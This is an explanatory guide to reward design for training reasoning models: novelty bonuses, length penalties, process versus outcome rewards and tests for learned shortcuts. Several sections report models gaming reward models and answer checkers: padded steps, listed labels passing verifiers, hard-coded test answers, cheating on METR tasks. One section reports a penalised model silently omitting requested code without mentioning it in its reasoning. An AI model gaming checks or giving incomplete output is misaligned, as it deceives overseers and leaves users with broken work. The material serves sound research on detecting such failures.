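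Dai and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base for 300 steps with a 3,000-token limit on responses. The bonus raised average accuracy on four mathematics test sets from 48.2% to 50.6%. Pass@16 on AIME 2024 rose from 41.9% to 48.5%, a gain of about two of the 30 problems.

They also tested a different signal with PPO. They gave its value network several output heads, trained each on a different sample of the data, and rewarded the policy where the heads' estimates of the expected reward differed. With 16 heads, average accuracy rose from 46.5% to 48.6%. This signal should reward noise less, because the heads' estimates for random text will converge once every head has trained on examples of it failing.

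### Normalise within the group

The raw scale of a novelty score depends on the measure and changes during training. In random network distillation, Burda et al. divide the bonus by a running estimate of its standard deviation. For language models, Maniparambil et al. and Motwani et al. standardise the scores and multiply them by 0.1, so a change in the raw scale can't make the bonus dominate the reward.

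Standardising novelty scores, like standardising lengths, can magnify trivial differences. Using a minimum value for the standard deviation prevents this. Scores of 0.100, 0.101 and 0.102 would normally become −1.22, 0 and +1.22, but with a minimum of 0.05 they become −0.02, 0 and +0.02.

Maniparambil and colleagues limit the standardised score to ±2, which solves a different problem by restraining a single extreme rollout. The limit can take effect only when at least six rollouts are correct, because the highest possible score among five is exactly 2.

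The bonus can enter before or after GRPO's own normalisation. Suppose four correct rollouts have novelty scores of 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.5, and the weight is 0.1:

| Where the bonus enters | Familiar solutions | Unusual solution |
|---|---|---|
| Added to the reward, before normalisation | −0.58 | +1.73 |
| Added to the advantage, after normalisation | +0.01 | +0.05 |

In the first case, the weight cancels and the update discourages three correct solutions because they are familiar. To avoid this, Hu and colleagues add the bonus afterwards. In an all-correct group, their bonus still favours the unusual solution but never gives any solution a negative advantage.

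### Reduce the weight over time

A bonus for surprise under the current policy may never fade on its own, because there is always more noise to produce. Dai and colleagues compared four schedules for its weight:

| Schedule | Average accuracy | AIME 2024 pass@16 |
|---|---|---|
| No bonus | 48.2% | 41.9% |
| Constant weight | 48.2% | 39.0% |
| Linear decrease | 48.7% | 40.4% |
| Cosine decrease | 49.7% | 44.9% |
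| High weight, then an abrupt drop | 50.6% | 48.5% |

With a constant weight, the bonus did not improve average accuracy, and the policy's entropy kept fluctuating. Dropping the weight abruptly worked best, which Dai and colleagues attribute to strong early exploration followed by training on correctness alone. They chose the best schedule on the same test sets they used to measure the 2.4-point improvement, so that figure is probably too high.

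### Train the explorer separately

All these safeguards still apply the bonus to the model that the developer intends to use. Punjwani and Goldblum apply it to a separate copy, called the explorer, and never deploy that copy. Their method, Exploration-Distillation (ExpDis), has three stages:

1. The explorer starts as a copy of the original model and trains for 200 updates with a novelty bonus.
2. A filter keeps the explorer's solutions that reach the right answer, finish within a token budget and contain no repetition loops. It passes on only the shortest solution to each problem, up to 500 in total.
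3. Another copy of the original model, the student, learns to imitate those solutions. It then trains for 100 updates with a correctness reward and no bonus.

The explorer's reward is

R = c + λ × novelty × [c = 1] + overlong

where c is 1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one. The bracket equals 1 for correct answers and 0 for wrong ones. The overlong term is 0 for most rollouts and falls to −1 over the last 6,554 tokens before the 32,768-token limit. The novelty score comes from random network distillation on the model's hidden states, and λ is 0.5. A correct rollout earns at least 0 and a wrong one at most −1, so no amount of novelty can put a wrong rollout ahead.

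Punjwani and Goldblum tested the method on Qwen3-1.7B, Qwen3-4B and Ministral-3-3B. They compared it with DAPO, a GRPO variant that, like DLER, raises the upper clipping limit and discards unanimous groups. Both methods used 300 reinforcement learning updates, each with 16 rollouts on four problems. The full version of ExpDis splits the 300 updates over several rounds, each starting from the previous round's student, and can run several explorers in parallel.

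The table gives average pass@1 and pass@64, in per cent, on AIME 2024, 2025 and 2026, MATH500 and Minerva-Math.

| Training | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-4B | Ministral-3-3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.4 / 73.8 | 61.1 / 79.9 | 28.0 / 56.5 |
| DAPO | 45.6 / 74.6 | 62.6 / 81.1 | 29.6 / 60.1 |
| DAPO, 1,200 updates | 47.3 / 76.2 | 63.6 / 82.8 | 30.9 / 62.4 |
| DAPO with the bonus added directly | 45.1 / 74.4 | 62.2 / 80.8 | 29.2 / 59.2 |
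| ExpDis, one round | 48.9 / 77.8 | 64.7 / 84.5 | 32.2 / 64.6 |
| ExpDis, several rounds | 51.8 / 83.0 | 66.5 / 87.6 | 34.8 / 72.6 |

The full method beat DAPO by 4 to 6 points on pass@1 and by 6 to 12 points on pass@64. The student's solutions also used more varied approaches. When a separately trained classifier grouped the 1.7B model's AIME 2024 answers by approach, there were 0.143 approaches per answer, compared with 0.096 after DAPO.

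Adding the correct-only bonus directly to DAPO gave slightly lower reported mathematics scores than plain DAPO on all three models, even at 64 attempts. On AIME 2024, the 1.7B model's distinct final answers rose from 8.5 to 9.4 per problem, and its wording became more varied. But each AIME problem has only one right answer, so the extra answers were wrong.

The direct bonus also modestly lowered scores on tests of general knowledge, logic and instruction-following, compared with the original model. Punjwani and Goldblum argue that a mathematics reward can't detect this damage, because the model can forget unrelated facts without losing any reward. The student's scores did not drop in this way.

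### How far to trust the comparison

Two rows of Punjwani and Goldblum's results need an explanation. The row for the direct bonus has 21 averages, covering seven values of k on three models. Each equals three-quarters of DAPO's score plus one-quarter of the original model's, to within 0.01 points. The scores in the row for 1,200 updates of DAPO are halfway between those for ordinary DAPO and one round of ExpDis, to the same precision. Separate training runs would be very unlikely to produce these patterns, so neither row is reliable evidence until someone re-evaluates the released checkpoints.

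It is therefore unclear whether a direct bonus lowers mathematics scores. On the same Qwen3-1.7B model, Hu and colleagues' correct-only bonus raised both pass@1 and pass@16. They used a different novelty measure and added the bonus after normalisation, either of which could explain the difference.

The evidence for ExpDis includes tests of its individual parts. On AIME 2024, one round brought the 1.7B model to 52.8%, compared with 50.1% for DAPO. Removing either the filter or the student's reinforcement learning stage lowered the score to 49.8%. Averaged over five tests, ExpDis scored 48.9% with random network distillation as its novelty measure and 47.4% and 48.1% with two alternatives, all above DAPO's 45.6%.

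However, the published tables don't include an explorer trained without a novelty bonus. Imitating short correct solutions and then resuming reinforcement learning might help even if the explorer were rewarded only for correctness. The student's reinforcement learning stage also used a fifth of DAPO's learning rate and a third as many updates, which could explain some of its better retention of general knowledge. The matched budget doesn't count the imitation stage. All three models have at most about 4 billion parameters and trained only on mathematics.

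A larger novelty bonus isn't always better, even with a separate explorer. Raising the bonus weight λ from 0.5 to 2 increased the 1.7B explorer's distinct answers on AIME 2024 from 12.6 to 23.6 per problem, but the student's fell from 9.9 to 7.9, below the original model's 8.9. The student was still more accurate than the original model. Over four rounds, lowering λ from 0.75 to 0.25 worked better than holding it at 0.5.

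### Rewarding novelty and brevity together

When a reward includes both a novelty bonus and a length penalty, the two weights set an exchange rate. Take the 0.1 per standard deviation that Maniparambil and Motwani used, and a length penalty of 0.3 per 4,000 tokens:

R = correct × (1 + 0.1 × z − 0.3 × L/4,000)

Here z is the standardised novelty score and L is the length. Each token reduces the reward by 0.3/4,000 = 0.000075, so one standard deviation of novelty offsets the penalty for 0.1/0.000075 ≈ 1,333 tokens.

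| Correct rollout | Tokens | Novelty | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual method | 1,000 | 0 | 0.925 |
| Unusual method | 2,000 | +1 | 0.950 |
| Longer unusual method | 3,000 | +1 | 0.875 |

The reward is higher for the 2,000-token solution than for the usual one, but not for the 3,000-token solution. A developer who would accept at most 200 extra tokens for one standard deviation of novelty should lower the novelty weight to 200 × 0.000075 = 0.015.

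GRPO's division by the standard deviation scales the novelty and length terms equally, so it doesn't change their relative weight. Normalising the two terms separately, as GDPO does, would change it. With equal weights, one standard deviation of novelty would then count as much as one standard deviation of length, which might be 50 tokens on one problem and 5,000 on another.

If the novelty weight falls from 0.1 to 0.02 during training while the length penalty stays fixed, one standard deviation of novelty offsets the length penalty on 267 tokens, down from 1,333. Answers may get shorter late in training for this reason alone.

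### Checking that novelty is not just length

The exchange rate is meaningful only if the novelty score doesn't rise just because a rollout is longer. Total surprisal does, since every extra token adds to it, so CDE averages surprisal over the tokens. Maniparambil and colleagues average the surprisal of only the 100 most surprising tokens, which can still favour long rollouts. Those 100 tokens are the top 1% of a 10,000-token rollout but the top 0.4% of a 25,000-token one, so the longer rollout tends to score higher even if its reasoning is no more unusual.

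In this example, four correct rollouts have novelty scores that rise with length:

| Tokens | Novelty | Bonus | Length penalty | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | −1.3 | −0.13 | 0.075 | 0.795 |
| 2,000 | −0.5 | −0.05 | 0.150 | 0.800 |
| 3,000 | +0.5 | +0.05 | 0.225 | 0.825 |
| 4,000 | +1.3 | +0.13 | 0.300 | 0.830 |

The longest rollout gets the highest reward despite the length penalty. In a linear fit, the scores rise by 0.88 standard deviations per 1,000 tokens, so the bonus adds 0.088 per 1,000 tokens while the penalty subtracts only 0.075.

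A developer can check for this before training:

1. Sample several correct rollouts on each of a few dozen problems, and record their lengths and standardised novelty scores.
2. Subtract each problem's average length and average score, then fit one line to all the results. This step matters because hard problems may lead to answers that are both longer and more unusual, even if the measure itself ignores length.
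3. Multiply the slope by the novelty weight and compare the result with the penalty per token. With the weights above, the bonus cancels the penalty at 0.75 standard deviations per 1,000 tokens.
4. Pad some of the solutions with sentences that repeat earlier steps, and score them again. The novelty score shouldn't rise.

The padding test helps explain a positive slope. If padding raises the score, the measure is rewarding length itself, and the developer can subtract the fitted effect of length before standardising. In the example, this would leave almost no difference between the four rollouts. If padding has no effect, the slope may be positive because unusual methods take more tokens. Subtracting the length effect would then remove some real novelty, so it is better to keep the score and adjust the exchange rate.

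The developer should repeat both tests on later checkpoints, because the policy may find a kind of padding that the first test didn't include.

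## Choosing between outcome and process rewards

Most of the length penalties and novelty bonuses above adjust outcome rewards, which score the final answer, rather than process rewards, which score the reasoning steps. Each kind misses some mistakes that the other could detect.

An outcome check accepts a right answer reached by bad reasoning. Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022), in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, give the example of a man who goes out three times a day and changes his face mask twice each time. Their model was asked how many masks he uses every two days. It correctly worked out six a day, but then wrote that "there are 2 days in a day" and multiplied six by two. The answer, 12, is right, so this rollout gets the full outcome reward.

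A step score can also go wrong in the opposite way, by rewarding steps that only look good. In *VeriGate*, Agrawal, Liu and Huang (2026) trained a small model to maximise the score from a process reward model, a trained model that grades intermediate steps. On a geometry question about nested circles and squares, the small model restated the problem, numbered its steps neatly and got the answer wrong, but the process reward model still gave the response a high score.

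### The first comparisons

Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind trained a 70-billion-parameter model on GSM8K and measured two kinds of error. Final-answer error is the share of problems the model answers incorrectly. Trace error is the share of correct answers whose reasoning contains at least one mistake, according to human annotators.

They trained by expert iteration, in which the model writes 96 solutions to each problem, then learns to imitate those a selection rule picks. One rule picked solutions with correct final answers. Another picked the solution scored highest by an outcome reward model, which was trained to predict whether the final answer would be right. A third used a process reward model to choose each step from 96 candidates. The process reward model's training data included 9,856 step labels from annotators who marked the first major mistake in 1,560 solutions.

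Some runs started from a model that had seen only five worked examples in its prompt, and others from a model that had learned to imitate human-written solutions. At test time, a reward model chose among 96 answers:

| Training | Final-answer error | Trace error |
|---|---|---|
| Five examples, then correct final answers | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Five examples, then outcome reward model | 13.8% | 5.5% |
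| Human solutions only | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Human solutions, then outcome reward model | 12.7% | 3.4% |
| Human solutions, then process reward model | 12.9% | 3.8% |

Training on final answers gave nearly as low a final-answer error as training on human solutions, but almost three times the trace error (mistakes in the reasoning steps). The trace figures are rough, because annotators checked only 200 solutions per model and often disagreed. The 12.4% trace error from training on final answers would fall to 2.1% if both annotators had to find a mistake in a solution, and rise to 22.8% if one were enough.

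The outcome reward model did surprisingly well at reducing trace error. Although it was trained only on final-answer labels, its predictions agreed with human step labels 85% of the time and with the final-answer labels only 77%. Uesato and colleagues suspect that recognising correct steps was easier for the model than recognising correct answers, which would have required computing them. They warn that this may not hold in other domains, where bad steps more often lead to results that people rate highly.

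*Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues at OpenAI, 2023) repeated the comparison with about 80 times as many step labels. Annotators rated each step of a solution as positive, negative or neutral and stopped at the first mistake. The resulting dataset, PRM800K, has about 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions. To get more from each label, the team mostly showed annotators solutions that reached a wrong answer but that the current process reward model had rated highly.

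A process reward model trained on this data chose among up to 1,860 solutions to each problem and solved 78.2% of a 500-problem sample of MATH. On 234 questions from recent science and mathematics exams, it chose a correct answer 72.9% of the time, compared with 63.8% for an outcome reward model and 61.3% for a majority vote.

The two reward models had learned from different sets of solutions, which weakens the comparison. Lightman and colleagues therefore trained smaller reward models on identical solutions, using their large process reward model instead of human annotators to label them. Step labels again did better at every amount of data. With few step labels and many outcome labels, the two methods performed about equally, which may be why Uesato and colleagues found so little difference in final answers.

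Lightman and colleagues used their reward model only to choose among finished solutions, not to train a policy. This matters because a policy trained against a reward model can learn to produce whatever text the reward model overrates, whereas a fixed policy produces such text only by chance.

### DeepSeek's objections

In its 2025 report on DeepSeek-R1, DeepSeek gave three reasons for avoiding process reward models:

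1. It is hard to define a step in general reasoning.
2. It is hard to tell whether a step is correct. Automatic labels may not be good enough, and human labelling doesn't scale.
3. A trained grader invites reward hacking, and retraining it takes more computation and complicates the work.

DeepSeek still considered these models useful for ranking finished answers or guiding a search, which is close to how Lightman and colleagues used theirs.

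Labels have since become easier to get. Math-Shepherd, which predates R1, judges a step by whether sampled continuations from it reach the right answer. *LeanPRM* (2026) trains a grader for ordinary written proofs on step labels from Lean, a program that checks formal proofs. Gan, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation*, combine a fifth of PRM800K with a larger number of easily obtained labels on final answers. They report an average improvement of 2.1% in reinforcement learning over Qwen2.5-Math-PRM, a widely used process reward model.

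Researchers have made less progress on defining a step. Agrawal and colleagues start a new step at every blank line, and they acknowledge that dividing the reasoning poorly can weaken the feedback. Their experiments show that reward hacking also remains a problem.

### Turning step scores into one reward

Standard GRPO needs one number per rollout, so a developer who uses step scores has to combine them. The choice of formula can reverse the ranking:

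| Solution | Step scores | Sum | Mean | Product | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 | 2.7 | 0.90 | 0.73 | 0.9 |
| Flawed and padded | 0.9, 0.9, 0.2, 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 | 4.7 | 0.78 | 0.12 | 0.2 |
| Sound but longer | ten scores of 0.9 | 9.0 | 0.90 | 0.35 | 0.9 |

The sum is higher for the flawed solution than for the short sound one because every extra step adds to the total. The flawed solution's last three steps are padding, and they contribute 2.7 of its 4.7 points. The mean ranks the two solutions correctly, but padding still raises the flawed solution's score. Its mean would be 0.67 without the last three steps, and would approach 0.9 with enough padding.

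Lightman and colleagues score a solution by the product of its step scores, which estimates the chance that every step is correct. Padding can't raise the product, because each score is between 0 and 1, but long solutions tend to score lower even when they are sound. A two-step solution with scores of 0.9 and 0.4 has a product of 0.36, slightly more than the 0.35 for a sound ten-step solution that scores 0.9 on every step. A policy could also raise its reward by merging several steps into one.

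The minimum step score avoids these problems because extra good steps don't change it. However, one grading error can give a sound solution a low reward. If the grader wrongly gives a low score to 2% of sound steps, a three-step solution has a 6% chance of at least one such error, and a 30-step solution has a 45% chance.

The minimum also gives no credit for correcting a mistake. Reasoning models often revise earlier steps, and Gan and colleagues designed their grader for this. For each step, it estimates the chance α that the step breaks a valid argument and the chance β that it repairs a broken one. If p is the chance that the argument was valid before the step, the chance afterwards is

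p′ = p × (1 − α) + (1 − p) × β

Suppose a rollout starts with p = 1. A routine first step with α = 0.05 lowers p to 0.95. The second step contains an error, with α = 0.8 and β = 0, so p falls to 0.19. The third step corrects the error, with α = 0.05 and β = 0.9, and p recovers to 0.91. The minimum value of p would still score the rollout at 0.19, while the final value reflects the correction.

### Rewarding progress between steps

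Another approach is to reward the change that a step makes:

progress = V(after the step) − V(before the step)

Here V is the chance that the model will reach the right answer from that point. A developer can estimate it by sampling continuations, as Math-Shepherd does for its labels. In this example, the developer samples eight continuations from each point until the rollout finishes with a correct answer:

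| Point in the rollout | Correct continuations | V | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 2 of 8 | 0.25 | |
| Sets up the equation | 4 of 8 | 0.50 | +0.25 |
| Restates the equation | 4 of 8 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Makes an arithmetic slip | 1 of 8 | 0.125 | −0.375 |
| Corrects the slip | 6 of 8 | 0.75 | +0.625 |
| Finishes | | 1 | +0.25 |

Restating the equation earns nothing, whereas a quality score would have given it 0.9. The entries add up to 0.75, the final result minus the starting chance of success. As in potential-based shaping, the intermediate values cancel, so padding can't raise the total. Progress rewards therefore help only if the algorithm credits each step separately.

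The reward has to include the negative entries. If the developer rewarded only the gains, this rollout would receive 1.125, while the same rollout without the slip would receive 0.75. The policy could then learn to make mistakes in order to fix them.

Sampling is also noisy and takes a lot of compute. With eight continuations and a true chance of one-half, each estimate has a standard error of 0.18, and the difference between two estimates has a standard error of 0.25, which is at least as large as the gain from setting up the equation. A 20-step rollout would need about 160 continuations. SWAP's step gains avoid these continuations by using the probability that the model assigns to the known answer.

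Even when estimated perfectly, progress measures whether a step is useful to the model, not whether it is valid. If the model usually recovers from a certain mistake, that mistake reduces measured progress only slightly. The sentence about two days in a day might not reduce it at all, since the model could still multiply by two.

### Rewards that combine steps and answers

Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, could check every step with a program, because they generated each arithmetic problem from a graph of its calculations. They compared the outcome reward with a weighted mixture,

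R = α × (answer correct) + (1 − α) × (share of steps correct)

and with a strict rule that rewards a correct answer only if every step is also correct. With α = 0.2, three rollouts with ten steps each would score as follows:

| Rollout | Answer only | Mixture | Strict rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answer, ten correct steps | 1 | 1.00 | 1 |
| Right answer, five correct steps | 1 | 0.60 | 0 |
| Wrong answer, nine correct steps | 0 | 0.72 | 0 |

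The mixture rewards the wrong answer with good steps more than the right answer with poor ones. The strict rule never favours a wrong answer, but it produces more groups in which every rollout scores 0, and the model learns nothing from those. Suppose 20% of rollouts reach the right answer and 12% do so with every step correct. In groups of six, the size Zhang and colleagues used, the share of all-zero groups rises from 26% when only the answer counts to 46% under the strict rule.

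Zhang and colleagues trained models with 100 million parameters on problems with 11 to 14 operations and tested them on problems with 15 to 20. Including the step check raised pass@1 by 4–5%. The mixture with α = 0.2 gave the best balance among the weights they tried, and they report further gains from the strict rule. However, their test also counts a solution as correct only if all its steps match, so the models trained on steps had practice at what the test measured. The model trained on answers alone may have found more right answers than its score suggests.

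Palandye, Glick and Kaul (2026), in *Reward Granularity in RLVR*, measured final-answer accuracy. They trained Qwen2.5-0.5B on GSM8K using GRPO, with five rollouts per problem and different weights on the outcome and process rewards. Their process reward is the share of the model's calculations that match a reference solution, with a penalty for using more than 1.5 times as many steps as the reference. They also had GPT-4o classify the models' reasoning errors, and checked reasoning quality on 45 questions.

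| Weight on steps | Weight on answer | Accuracy | Valid reasoning | Average deviation from reference length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 63.7% | 22% | 6.5 steps |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 61.1% | 60% | 3.5 steps |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 57.4% | not reported | not reported |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 49.3% | not reported | not reported |
| 0 | 1 | 53.8% | 40% | 3.6 steps |

The published figures show the opposite of the abstract's claim that training on steps alone produced more valid reasoning and a length closer to the reference than training on answers alone. The model trained on steps alone was the most accurate, but it often repeated steps and contradicted itself, and only about 10 of its 45 solutions had valid reasoning. With a 10% weight on the answer, about 27 solutions had valid reasoning, but accuracy was 2.6 points lower.

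The name "process-only" is also slightly misleading, because the last calculation in a GSM8K solution usually gives the answer, so matching the reference steps includes matching the answer. The reward can vary within a group even when all five answers are wrong, which probably helps a weak model. But it gives less credit to a valid method whose intermediate calculations differ from the reference.

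### Using a process reward model only when every answer fails

Both of those experiments had reference steps to compare against. Without them, a developer has to rely on a trained grader, and Agrawal and colleagues tested how much authority to give it. Their method, VeriGate, has a simple rule:

- If a group contains right and wrong answers, use ordinary GRPO and ignore the step scores.
- If every answer is wrong, use the step scores to compute the advantages.
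- If every answer is right, make no reward-driven update.

Problems on which every sampled rollout fails are common. Before training, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct produced no correct rollouts on 45.6% of MATH training problems, and the figure was still 39.9% after one pass of GRPO through the data.

The table compares ways of training this model. The last column averages the published scores on six mathematics tests.

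| Reward | GSM8K | MATH500 | AMC | Average of six tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness, GRPO | 71.1% | 39.8% | 15.1% | 24.8% |
| Correctness, Dr. GRPO | 71.8% | 44.4% | 15.7% | 26.6% |
| Product of step scores, always | 31.2% | 14.2% | 3.6% | 10.0% |
| Product of step scores, only when all answers fail | 71.0% | 39.6% | 25.3% | 26.7% |
| VeriGate's step advantages, always | 67.7% | 34.0% | 7.2% | 21.7% |
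| VeriGate | 72.1% | 41.6% | 27.7% | 27.8% |

Replacing correctness with the product of step scores as the reward ruined the model. Using that product only for groups in which every answer was wrong raised the average to 26.7%, and crediting individual steps added about one more point. Most of the benefit came from rewarding correctness whenever the answer checker could provide a useful signal.

Agrawal and colleagues report average gains over GRPO of about 20% for this model and 12% for a 7-billion-parameter one. These figures average relative changes, and small tests dominate them. For example, the larger model went from 6.67% to 10% on AIME 2024, a 50% relative gain from solving one more problem out of 30. In percentage points, the average gains were 3.0 and 1.6. Dr. GRPO came within 1.2 points of VeriGate on the smaller model without using a process reward model, and it beat VeriGate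 on MATH500.

In a separate run on hard problems, the model also exploited the reward. The product of step scores rose quickly while correctness stayed nearly flat. High-scoring wrong responses were longer than low-scoring ones, had more steps and overused certain stylistic words. Padding alone can't raise a product, so the formula evidently didn't protect against text that the grader overrated at every step.

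A different grader exposed the problem. Models trained on the hard problems received these average scores:

| Training | Grader used in training | Independent grader | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product of step scores | 0.508 | 0.033 | 1.7% |
| VeriGate | 0.201 | 0.142 | 1.6% |

A high score from the training grader combined with a low score from the independent grader is a useful warning sign. Agrawal and colleagues also read VeriGate's higher score from the independent grader as evidence of better reasoning, but the VeriGate model gave no more correct answers than the model trained on the exploited reward. Training the 7-billion-parameter model on the product alone did much less damage and left its average only one point below GRPO's.

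VeriGate's formula for all-wrong groups has a weakness of its own. It adds up the scores from each step to the end of the rollout, then standardises those totals across the group. *DeepSeekMath* standardises the individual scores first and adds them up afterwards. Suppose the short three-step solution and the padded six-step one from the earlier table form a group in which both final answers are wrong:

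| Step | VeriGate advantage | *DeepSeekMath* advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Last step of the short rollout, score 0.9 | −1.31 | +0.35 |
| Step before the error in the padded rollout, score 0.9 | +1.12 | −1.41 |
| The error, score 0.2 | +0.36 | −1.77 |
| First padding step, score 0.9 | +0.20 | +1.06 |

VeriGate's formula reinforces the error because three more steps follow it, and it discourages the last step of the short rollout because no steps follow it. Agrawal and colleagues prove that adding a constant to every total leaves their advantages unchanged. The proof doesn't cover a grader that overrates every step by 0.1, because that bias raises the first total by 0.6 in the six-step rollout but by only 0.3 in the three-step one. Agrawal and colleagues limited the smaller model's responses to 512 tokens, which left little room for padding. With a higher limit, the order used in *DeepSeekMath*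 looks safer, although it still rewards padding after an error.

### When models game the answer checker

A policy can exploit outcome checkers as well as process reward models. In *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026) studied problems in which a model has to find a rule from labelled examples, such as which trains go east. A correct solution might be "trains carrying red cars go east". Models trained with RLVR often listed each train's direction instead (train 1 goes east, train 2 goes west and so on). The list agrees with every example, so a checker that tests only those examples accepts it.

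Helff and colleagues found this behaviour in GPT-5 and Olmo3 but not in GPT-4o, GPT-4.5 or Ministral, which had no RLVR training. The two groups also differ in many other ways, so this comparison alone can't prove that RLVR caused the behaviour. To remedy this behaviour, they test the same output on an equivalent version of the problem. If the checker renames train 1 as train 7, the rule about red cars still works but the list fails.

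Optimisation can lower correctness while raising the reward. Suppose a checker rejects 10% of correct programs because of an unreliable test, but accepts every program that stores the answers to the visible tests. A policy that always writes a correct program earns an average reward of 0.9, while one that always stores the answers earns 1. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) derives conditions under which training increases the checker's reward and reduces correctness. In its experiments, a correction based on audits reduced hacking and raised correctness. The experiments used contextual bandits, which are simple problems with a single choice per attempt, so they give little evidence of how many audits a reasoning model would need.

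Finding the checker's faults before training takes less work than finding them later. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) does this by fuzzing, which means running the checker on many deliberately tricky outputs to see which it wrongly accepts. For instance, a checker for programs may run only the visible tests, or it may accept printed text as proof of success. A program that only prints "all tests passed" would expose the second fault.

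Cheating can also make a capability measurement almost meaningless. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for a task that the model completes half the time. In June 2026, METR reported that the horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was 11.3 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success. METR considers neither figure robust. Similarly, the treatment of timing exploits can decide whether a program looks fast.

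### Matching the reward to the task

Uesato and colleagues recommend outcome rewards where a reliable and complete measure of success exists, and process rewards elsewhere. They also give a reason to favor process rewards that doesn't depend on accuracy. If a developer rewards an assistant for its users' satisfaction over many conversations, the assistant may learn to steer users towards preferences that are easier to satisfy. If people instead judge each action by itself, a later change in the users' preferences doesn't raise the reward for the action that caused it.

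Rewarding the content of a model's reasoning can also teach the model to hide its intent. OpenAI states in "Towards safety cases for frontier AI training" (September 2026) that it withholds the chain of thought from automated graders. A developer who does this to preserve monitorability can still grade the solution steps that the model presents to the user.

| Task | Suggested reward | Main precaution |
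|---|---|---|
| Mathematics with a known final answer | Outcome | Have people read a sample of the correct solutions |
| Programs | Outcome, with hidden tests | Fuzz the checker before training |
| Finding a rule from examples | Outcome, on renamed or unseen examples | Reject lists of the given labels |
| Problems on which every rollout fails | Outcome, with step scores for all-wrong groups only | Compare the scores with an independent grader |
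| Worked solutions for students | Correct answer only if every presented step passes | Start with problems easy enough to earn some reward |
| Written proofs with no final answer to check | Minimum of the step scores | Use formal checks where possible, and allow for corrected errors |
| Actions that can influence later feedback | Human approval of each action | Keep later user ratings out of the reward |

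## Testing the trained model for shortcuts and unreadable reasoning

A model can keep its accuracy on the training problems while learning to skip checks or to leave the real reason for an answer out of its chain of thought. Testing for this requires three models: the original, the trained model, and a control trained without the added reward term.

In early 2026, a team in MATS, a mentorship programme for AI safety research, spent two weeks looking for side effects of length penalties. They trained Qwen3-4B with Arora and Zanette's relative penalty on about 2,400 of the same mathematics problems, and cut its output to as little as 15% of the original length. They saw no reward collapse. They also trained a control for 100 steps with the penalty weight α set to zero, but did not include it in every test.

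### New and altered problems

Problems published after the original model's training cutoff are the safest choice for a first test, because the model can't have memorised their answers. The MATS team used AIME 2025 for this reason and found that accuracy held up with and without the penalty. But they sampled only one answer to each of the 30 problems at each checkpoint. At an accuracy of 65%, that gives a standard error of almost 9 percentage points, so the test could detect a large drop in accuracy but not a loss of 5 points.

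If accuracy is near 90%, each model must give about 290 answers for a 5-point difference to reach two standard errors. Near 50%, each must give about 800. Giving both models the same problems usually reduces these numbers, because the developer can ignore every problem on which they agree. Suppose the control solves 24 problems that the penalised model misses, and the penalised model solves 10 that the control misses. The difference is (24 − 10)/√(24 + 10) = 2.4 standard errors. A split of 20 to 14 would give only 1.0, which could easily be luck.

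New problems of the same kind won't reveal a shortcut that still works on them. For that, the developer has to alter the condition on which the shortcut depends. Take the model that learned from calendar problems in ordinary years and always gives February 28 days. One test set would use new dates in ordinary years, and another would move the same dates to leap years. In this invented example, every problem spans the end of February:

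| Model | Ordinary years | Leap years | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 90% | 86% | 4 points |
| Control | 94% | 89% | 5 points |
| Trained with a length penalty | 94% | 71% | 23 points |

The two trained models show no difference in accuracy in ordinary years. In leap years, the penalised model's accuracy drops 18 points more than the control's, which suggests that the penalty taught it to skip the check. If both trained models had dropped 23 points, the training problems would be at fault, and the solution would be to add leap years to them.

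### Tasks that need exhaustive checking

A length penalty favours any strategy that solves the training problems with fewer tokens. Skimming can be one, so the developer should also test the model on tasks it can do reliably only by checking every item.

The MATS team gave the model a 2,500-token text with one spelling mistake, "independant", and asked how many mistakes the text contained. The original Qwen3-4B recited and checked each word, and answered correctly 94% of the time. After 100 training steps with α = 0.4, accuracy was 84%. In half of the wrong answers, the model had checked the text paragraph by paragraph and found no mistakes. These made up about 8% of all answers, enough to account for most of the drop in accuracy.

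With 100 attempts per model, the 10-point difference is about 2.3 standard errors. The model's chain of thought also began with a decision to go paragraph by paragraph, so the penalty seems to have changed its plan as well as shortened its wording. A prompt to work step by step restored the original strategy, so the model could still check each word.

This result has two weaknesses. The team compared the penalised model with the original rather than the control, so training on mathematics may have caused some of the change. All 100 attempts used the same text, so a model that always answered "one" would have scored 100%. A stronger test would use many texts, each with zero to four mistakes, and require the model to list the misspelled words. Putting some mistakes near the end would show whether the model stops checking partway through.

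The team's other test, which used code-refactoring tasks, did include the control. In each task, the model receives the code for a class, turns one of its methods into a standalone function, and returns the whole class with the necessary changes. The team sampled 50 answers per task from the original model, the control, and their most compressed model, which had trained for 100 steps at α = 0.4 and another 60 at α = 0.6.

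On two tasks, the compressed model's accuracy fell sharply. It wrote the new function correctly and copied the class up to where the old method had been, but then it often stopped, leaving out all the later methods, none of which needed a change. When the team reordered the code so that a later method needed a change, performance fully recovered.

The MATS team describe this as a mild form of laziness, because the model made all the important edits and omitted only code that the user already had. A user might consider it more serious, because the task asked for the complete code and pasting the answer over the old class would delete working methods. The penalty directly encouraged the omission, since it counted tokens in the final answer as well as in the chain of thought. Penalizing only the chain of thought would remove this incentive, although the model could then move its reasoning into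 the answer.

A language model that read the chains of thought could not predict when the compressed model would leave methods out, because the reasoning contained no mention of it. A developer therefore has to check the output itself, for example by comparing the list of methods before and after.

### Abilities outside the training domain

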